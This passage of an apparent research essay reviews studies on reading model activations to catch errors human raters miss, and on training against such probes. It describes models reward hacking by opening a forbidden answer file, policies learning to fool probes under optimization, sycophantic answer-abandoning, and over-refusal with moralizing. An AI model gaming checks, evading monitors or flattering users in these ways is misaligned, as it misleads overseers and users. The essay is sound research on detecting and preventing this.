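where $G$ stands for the scores on mathematics and $X$ for an equal mixture of both kinds of score. Suppose half of the solutions score 1 and half score −1. If every political claim scores 0, the relative confidence is 100%. If the political claims also score 1 and −1 in equal numbers, it is 50%. All the methods that had no labels for the task stayed below 60%, even though some judged the mathematics well, with an AUROC above 0.8. A developer couldn't have told from the scores which questions had an answer.

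Combining methods helped in some cases, such as the political statements, but no combination worked reliably across the tests. The researchers didn't test methods that fine-tune the whole model, which might do better. They also acknowledge that the mixture of arithmetic and politics is unrealistic, and that some methods just separated the two sources. Their broader warning still applies to new-output errors. A developer who needs these methods because no trustworthy labels exist also has no labels to check whether the methods have failed.

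### Programs, long answers and proofs

Probes do better when developers have correctness labels for similar tasks, as they often do for code. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters four candidate programs for each task. A probe scored the programs from the models' activations, and the researchers counted how often the correct one scored highest. Guessing would pick the correct program 25% of the time.

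The 24 set-ups tested differed in the method for computing the direction, the activations used and the wording of the prompt. The table gives the best result for two of the models. BigCodeBench tasks call external software libraries, while HumanEval problems are short and self-contained.

| Model and test tasks | Probe fitted on the same benchmark | Probe fitted on MBPP+, another benchmark | Probe fitted on tasks written by a model |
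|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, BigCodeBench | 73.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| OpenCoder, BigCodeBench | 74.8% | 53.8% | 36.0% |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 64.7% | 59.9% | 64.4% |
| OpenCoder, HumanEval | 66.8% | 71.3% | 70.5% |

On HumanEval, the probes transferred well from other tasks. On BigCodeBench, they lost much of their accuracy, and those trained on model-written tasks were not far above guessing. Some set-ups did much worse than guessing on BigCodeBench. A few that used Qwen, one of the other models, selected the correct program less than 10% of the time, so they were systematically selecting wrong ones.

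The results in the table are also optimistic because they come from the best of 24 set-ups, chosen after the results were known. No set-up was best on both benchmarks. Averaging the activations over the whole program worked better on BigCodeBench, while reading only the last token worked better on HumanEval. A developer would need some correct labels for a new kind of output to know which set-up to use on it.

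It is also uncertain what these probes detect. In each pair used for fitting, the correct program was the benchmark's reference solution and the wrong one came from a language model, so the two could differ in style as well as correctness. To remove such differences, Ribeiro and colleagues made small changes to correct programs, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and kept the changed versions that failed the tests. On BigCodeBench, probes fitted on these pairs told the two versions apart with high accuracy, but that accuracy didn't carry over to choosing among the original candidates, so the probes apparently detect small planted bugs rather than correctness in general.

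Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, read the activations of a 4-billion-parameter model before it had written any code. On 444 programming tasks, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, perhaps because longer tasks tend to be harder. After Di Cicco removed the part of the activations that varied linearly with length, the probe still reached 0.842.

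Such a probe doesn't take the program as input, so it can't find a bug. If the model writes five programs for the same task and two are wrong, all five get the same score. A developer could still use the scores to decide which tasks need more careful review. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, uses activations to rank a program's lines by how likely they are to be faulty, after a first check of the program as a whole. A rater with ten minutes might be helped more by a flagged line than by a low score for the whole program.

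For answers in ordinary language, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on trivia questions to predict, before a model answered, whether it would be right. The probes also worked on other sets of factual questions and did better than the models' stated confidence, but they were less accurate on questions that required mathematical reasoning. They may be detecting whether the model can recall a fact, which helps little when it has to work out the answer.

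Long reasoning can also make errors harder for a linear probe to predict. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural networks on GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons at length before answering. Both used activations from before the answer to predict whether the majority of five attempts would be right. At the model's high reasoning setting, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.64 and the network's was 0.76. The activations therefore held some information that a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, could not extract. A more flexible probe can recover it, but it can also learn a more complicated imitation of a rater.

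A probe can reach high accuracy on text of this sort by detecting a trivial feature. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but differences in task format explained all of it. A probe for long answers would need a similar check, such as a comparison with a classifier given only the length and layout.

None of these experiments used proofs. Proofs that software can check would be a natural starting point, because their labels don't depend on a reviewer. The more important cases are proofs like the unreviewed ones OpenAI released, where a probe would have to detect errors in steps that nobody has formalized.

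### Accuracy on the outputs that raters accept

The code studies grade their probes against test suites, and none of these experiments reports how a probe and human raters did on the same outputs. So even a high AUROC doesn't show that a probe catches errors people miss.

Suppose there are 100 right programs, all of which raters accept, and 100 wrong ones, of which they accept 50. Now take a probe that only computes whether a rater would approve. It ranks every right program above the 50 wrong ones that raters rejected, and it ties with the 50 that they accepted. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is

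$$0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.5=0.75.$$

Although the detector looks useful, its AUROC is 0.5 on the programs that raters accepted, so it does no better than chance at finding the errors they missed. A developer therefore needs the AUROC among accepted outputs, where the raters' verdicts are all "yes" and can't separate right from wrong.

Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful without being more accurate than raters, as long as its errors differ from theirs. If raters and a probe each miss 40% of wrong programs and their misses are independent, only 16% get past both. If they miss the same programs, the probe catches no additional errors.

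Wen and colleagues could have tested whether activations reveal errors that people miss, because they had programs, human verdicts on them, full test suites and access to the activations. They reported how well the probe did on the model's programs overall, but not on the ones that raters had wrongly accepted.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares new-output errors with corpus errors either. A test of this would be fairer if it used the same kind of program throughout and varied what the training text contains about it. If it compared programs with popular misconceptions instead, a difference could come from the subject or from how hard the items are.

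A researcher would start with programming problems written after the model's pretraining text was collected, such as calculating points under the invented rules of an imaginary club. A second model, trained with RLHF, would write programs to solve them. Several raters would judge each program within ten minutes, and the researcher would keep the programs that most raters accepted. Full test suites would supply the gold labels. Some of the accepted programs would be correct, and the rest would contain errors that most raters missed and that were not assessed in any earlier text.

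The researcher would then assign the programs at random to three groups and continue the first model's pretraining on newly written documents about some of them:

| Group | Documents about wrong programs | Documents about right programs | Kind of error this imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdicts | None | None | New-output error |
| Mistaken verdicts | Reviewers approve them | Reviewers approve them | Corpus error without a correction |
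| Mistaken verdicts and corrections | Most reviewers approve them, a few explain the fault | Reviewers approve them | Popular misconception with a correction |

Right programs need documents too. Otherwise, a probe could tell right from wrong by whether the model had read about a program before.

Next, the researcher would fit one probe on programs for other problems that don't appear in the added documents. Its training set should include some programs that raters wrongly approved, with corrected labels, so that the probe doesn't learn to detect rater approval instead of correctness. The researcher would then compare the probe's AUROC across the groups. To show how much information about correctness the activations contain, the researcher would also fit a probe on correct labels within each group and test it on held-out programs.

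The experiment would have to be fairly large. With 200 right and 200 wrong programs in each group, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, so two groups would have to differ by about 0.07 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Three groups need 600 wrong programs that raters accepted. If raters accept half of the wrong programs, they must judge 1,200 wrong programs. With three raters per program and ten minutes per judgment, that takes 600 hours, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' whole human study.

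Training on a batch of new documents may also affect a model differently than scattered remarks in a huge corpus do. As a check, the researcher could include faults that rest on real misconceptions, such as a program that treats 1900 as a leap year on the belief that every fourth year is one. With a model whose pretraining text is public, the researcher could confirm which verdicts that text contains.

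If the probe does clearly better on programs without verdicts than on those with only mistaken ones, the argument's central claim is right, and it helps that the raters' mistake is absent from the training text. If the probe does equally well on both groups, mistaken verdicts do little harm and the probe has no special advantage on new errors. If it does best on the programs with corrections, recalling a correction helps more than never having read the mistake.

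The probe could also stay near 0.5 in every group. If new probes fitted on correct labels within the groups do well, the model represents the faults and the original probe missed them, possibly because it predicts what raters would say. If the new probes also fail, the model probably can't recognize the faults, and the researcher would have to repeat the test with a more capable model.

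## Using a model's own concept of correctness as the training reward

The tests so far measured probes on outputs a model had already written. Using a probe's score as the reward changes the outputs. Since the developer fitted the probe on an earlier model's outputs, a policy that has trained long enough will write things that are new to both the probe and the raters.

Selection can also defeat a probe that looked accurate at first, just as it can mislead a rater who picks among several attempts. If the probe passes only 5% of a policy's wrong programs, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring of 32 independent attempts at a problem the policy can't solve, a wrong program gets through 81% of the time. Reinforcement learning also favors outputs that the probe scores highly, including wrong ones. The result in practice depends partly on whether it is easier for the policy to produce correct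 outputs or ones that the probe misjudges.

### Teaching a model to take back false claims

Prasad and colleagues used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model states as fact. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model with 12 billion parameters. They had it write long answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro then listed the checkable claims in each answer and looked them up on the web. It checked every claim twice, and the researchers kept a verdict only if both checks agreed. Of about 5 million claims, 65% were supported, 23% were unsupported, and the rest were undecided. An average answer contained 65 claims, about 15 of them unsupported.

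The researchers fitted four probes to labels from Gemini. These were small networks rather than the weighted sums described earlier, because judging a claim requires combining information from many tokens. Training then went as follows:

1. **Finding claims.** The policy writes an answer, and a frozen copy of the original model reads it. One probe uses the copy's activations to mark where each checkable claim begins and ends.
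2. **Classifying them.** A second probe estimates the probability that each claim is false. Claims that score at least 0.7 go on to the next step.
3. **Offering a choice.** In a separate prompt, the policy sees the flagged claim and can keep it, retract it or correct it. It also writes a short continuation that carries out its choice.
4. **Scoring the choice.** The frozen copy reads the continuation. A third probe scores corrections, which have to replace the false claim without adding a new error. A fourth scores retractions, which have to withdraw the specific thing that was wrong.
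5. **Updating the policy.** Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring continuations more likely. The researchers ran 360 steps of this.

Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the reward was capped at 0.65 for a retraction and 0.95 for a correction. The original model also judged style, and continuations it rated as vague or unreadable received no reward or a small penalty.

In one example, the policy wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business in 2005. The Commission did block the merger, but in 2019. The policy then added that it wasn't aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005 and that the reader should check the source. Gemini counted this as a good retraction.

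### Where the 58% comes from

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. This figure includes a further use of the probes after training, in which the policy writes 32 continuations for each flagged claim. The system goes with the choice that most of them make and keeps the highest-scoring continuation of that kind. Averages over three runs show where the reduction came from:

| What changed | False claims per answer | Share of the reduction |
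|---|---|---|
| The trained policy makes fewer false claims | 17.5 to 15.8 | 10 points |
| Corrections and retractions appear in the answer as the policy writes it | 15.8 to 9.6 | 35 points |
| The policy fixes or withdraws flagged claims | 9.6 to 7.4 | 13 points |

The first 10 points came from the policy's original answers, which became somewhat more accurate even though the researchers rewarded only what it did about flagged claims. The policy made as many claims as before, so it hadn't simply become more cautious.

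The largest part of the 58% reduction in hallucinations comes from how a correction affects the text that follows. Once an answer contains a phrase such as "actually, let me check that", the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of it, even without training on the reward. When Prasad and colleagues put the untrained model into the same system, hallucinations fell by 31%, mostly for this reason. Training on the probes' scores therefore accounts for less than half of the 58%.

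The last 13 points are a net figure. The policy fixed or properly withdrew about 3.1 false claims per answer, but it also "corrected" or withdrew about 0.9 true ones that the probe had flagged by mistake. The untrained model left more than a third of such true claims unchanged, whereas the trained policy left almost none. Only corrections and retractions could earn reward, so the policy learned to correct or withdraw almost any claim the probe flagged, even when the probe was wrong.

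Some retractions also went too far. In one answer, the policy invented a businessman called Sigmund Eisner for the tax case *Eisner v. Macomber*, then withdrew the whole case as unknown to tax law, although it is a well-known US Supreme Court decision. In about 3% of answers, a mistake of this kind near the start derailed the rest. The probes also missed 44% of the false claims in the final system's answers.

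### Errors inherited from the grader

Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also judged the final results. In the notation used earlier, the probe's score is $R^{\text{train}}$, and Gemini's verdict replaces $R^{\text{human}}$. Training on the probe's score also improved Gemini's verdicts. Among the false claims that the system caught, the share that Gemini judged fixed or properly withdrawn rose from 17% to 52%, even without choosing among 32 continuations. This is good evidence that the policy didn't merely exploit differences between the probe's scores and Gemini's verdicts, but it provides little evidence about whether those verdicts were correct.

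Suppose an answer-writing model makes 100 false claims and Gemini detects 90 of them. The other 10 repeat an error found on many websites. A probe that reproduced Gemini's labels perfectly would miss the same 10. If training removed the 90, Gemini would detect no false claims, even if the 10 had increased to 30. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which should reveal Gemini's common mistakes but could easily miss a rare one that training has made more frequent.

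Web search also limits which errors the labels can cover. Gemini can check the Siemens and Alstom claim because the right date is online. If nobody has written about an output, such as an unreviewed proof, Gemini has to judge it itself. The experiment therefore mostly concerns errors that someone could catch with a search engine and enough time. It had no human raters, so it can't show how many of the removed claims a rater would have believed.

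The study offers some support for reading a model's activations instead of asking the model. The researchers had the untrained model write 256 continuations for each flagged claim, then selected the best one using either the probes or the model's own grades, given in words. With the probes, 34% of the false claims were fixed or properly withdrawn, compared with 22% with the model's grades. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on verbal grades of this kind hallucinated more than before. But the probes were trained on more than 600,000 graded continuations and the model's verbal grading used none, so the labels may explain much of the difference between 34% and 22%.

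### A shortcut the developers knew about

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used an internal signal as a penalty in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They work at Goodfire, as does Prasad's team, and several people contributed to both papers, so the results aren't fully independent.

They trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives a range whose lowest number is always the target, but the model has to discover this pattern. A separate file contains the target, and the prompt forbids the model to open it. The model earns a reward for finding a correct solution, and slightly more for finding it in fewer attempts. It can earn the full reward either by opening the file or by learning the pattern.

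With the ordinary reward, the share of attempts that peeked rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers then subtracted from the reward a cheating score read from the model's activations. Some versions used a probe fitted on permitted and forbidden actions in the game. Others used a direction computed from examples of proper and cheating solutions to general programming tasks. In all versions, peeking nearly stopped within about ten updates, and the model ended up solving 96 to 98% of the problems honestly. A random direction had no such effect. Leaving out the attempts that peeked worked in only one of three runs.

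The change carried over to chess, which the model hadn't trained on. Each chess puzzle came with a forbidden file containing the best move. The original model looked at the file in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on Countdown, it looked in 99%. After training with the penalty, it looked in no more than 0.4% and solved between 48% and 71% honestly. The 71% result came from scoring the policy's text with a separate frozen model. Fel and colleagues call that model Qwen3.6-35B in one place and the frozen base in another. If it was the larger Qwen model, its size may have helped as much as its being frozen.

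This gives some support to the premise that a concept extends to new cases, but the second case closely resembles the first. In both, a file holds the answer and the prompt forbids opening it. The developers also knew about the shortcut in advance and could detect it from a log of which files the model opened. They didn't compare their penalty with one based directly on that log, the obvious choice in practice.

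Training against a probe can make the probe unreliable. Before training, the original Countdown probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on permitted and forbidden actions) of 98%. After 150 updates, its balanced accuracy was between 87 and 90% in the versions that used the probe's score only as part of the reward, and 57%, not much better than guessing, in a version that also sent the training updates through the score itself. When the researchers fitted a new linear probe to each trained model, balanced accuracy returned to 97 or 98%.

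So the information was still there, but recovering it took new labels. Labels for peeking take almost no effort to get, but to label a new-output error, someone first has to find examples of it in the latest policy's outputs, and raters are accepting those examples as correct.

Fel and colleagues also studied a version of OLMo 3, an open model, that preference training had made more likely to abandon its answer when a user objected. A model acting as judge found such flattery in fewer than 1% of the training examples, and removing suspicious examples barely helped. The researchers instead penalized the model being trained whenever its preference between two answers depended on a direction associated with flattery. This largely prevented the increase in abandoned answers and kept the other benefits of the training.

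A developer might try the same thing with persuasiveness, which people can label even when they can't label correctness. The paper doesn't test this. Because correct answers are often persuasive, penalizing persuasiveness might also make the policy less accurate.

### Describing the rater to the model

Another approach tells the model about the rater's weakness instead of working with its activations. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of the evaluator to every training prompt. The model can then learn that it earned a certain reward because that evaluator was careless. When people use the model, the prompt describes a strict evaluator instead.

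The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and one-digit sums. A user proposes an answer, which is wrong about half the time, and the model labels it correct or incorrect. Rejecting a wrong answer earns 1. Accepting one earns $s$, a measure of the evaluator's suggestibility that varies between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. The prompt gives $s$ as a percentage from 33% to 100%, and the final test uses 0%, which never appeared in training.

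False agreement fell to 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained on the same rewards without the description. Descriptions that didn't match the actual rewards made no difference (47.6%). Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These figures are averages over nine runs. In six of them the model learned to respond to the description, while in the other three it kept the original model's tendency to agree.

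The false agreement rates seem to be shares of all problems, because the untrained model's rate and its accuracy add up to exactly 100%. If so, the model without descriptions accepted nearly all the wrong answers, and the model with descriptions accepted about 43% of them.

The test was also easier than the method's name suggests. In half of the training examples, $s$ was below 1, so rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than accepting it. The model therefore had to extend a pattern from fairly strict evaluators to a very strict one. Without the description, accepting and rejecting a wrong answer earn the same on average, so training put little pressure on the comparison model to change. Harris and colleagues also chose which version of each model to keep by testing the versions with an evaluator stricter than any in training. That requires knowing the right answers, and a developer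 facing new-output errors may not know them.

A second experiment had a more mixed result. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted text, with or without a label for the slant, and then asked it for unbiased answers. The model trained with labels was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the model trained without them. Before fine-tuning, the original model was even-handed 82.0% of the time, so the labels prevented only part of the decline.

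This might work for an error that nobody has described if the developer can describe its cause. The prompt "the evaluator has ten minutes and will try three short queues" doesn't mention how the ticket program makes change, but the model can still learn from it that such an evaluator accepts programs that fail on longer queues. A later prompt could then describe an evaluator who runs every test. This helps only if the model can distinguish the programs that would pass, so the method depends on the same knowledge as a probe would.

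The description leaves out any weakness that nobody has noticed. If raters also trusted programs with tidy comments and no developer knew this, the model would learn that every evaluator rewards tidy comments. It would have no reason to expect the strict one to differ. Harris and colleagues accept that descriptions will be imperfect, but argue that it is easier to say how feedback was given than to give feedback that reflects what people want. That seems right for limits that a developer sets, such as time and tools, but less convincing for habits of judgement that raters themselves don't notice.

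They also acknowledge that a model might interpret a description of an ideal evaluator in terms of the real evaluators it has encountered. "Runs every test" might then mean "runs a few more tests than usual".

### Safeguards when the errors are new

A frozen reader helps because its activations can't change to suit the policy. Using a copy from before RLHF also helps, because that copy never learned from raters' verdicts. Prasad and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model, so earlier human ratings may have influenced what their probes could read.

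The policy can still learn to produce text that a frozen reader scores wrongly. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues used a frozen copy's score as the whole reward for making a model less harmful. A standard measure of harmfulness fell from 0.70 to 0.01, although the model also refused more harmless requests. With much longer training, the answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which still received good scores. Anyone who read those answers would have noticed the problem, but a drift towards subtle errors that both the rater and the probe accept would go unnoticed.

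Fresh checks are therefore more important for new errors than for known ones. At intervals during training, the developer could take a random sample of the outputs that both the raters and the probe accept, and run full test suites on the programs or give the proofs to experts. The checker should not be the source of the probe's labels, because it may repeat the same mistakes. If 5% of accepted outputs were wrong, even 60 checks would find at least one error more than 95% of the time. A computer can test 60 programs in minutes, but experts could need months to check 60 research-level proofs. When a check finds an error, the developer can add that output to the probe's training set with a corrected label.

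Limiting optimization keeps the policy's outputs closer to those the developer tested the probe on. Prasad and colleagues penalized the policy for moving away from a reference model, and the trained policy's predictions differed only slightly from the original model's. But they replaced the reference with the current policy every 192 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without limiting its total size. They think the intended behaviour was easier for their policy to learn than evading the probe, and that more optimization could plausibly change this.

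How soon a policy starts to exploit the probe depends on how many of the problems it can solve, so no fixed number of training steps is safe for every task. The fresh checks give a better stopping rule. If the probe's average score keeps rising while the share of outputs that pass the checks stays the same or falls, the developer should stop training and refit the probe before resuming.
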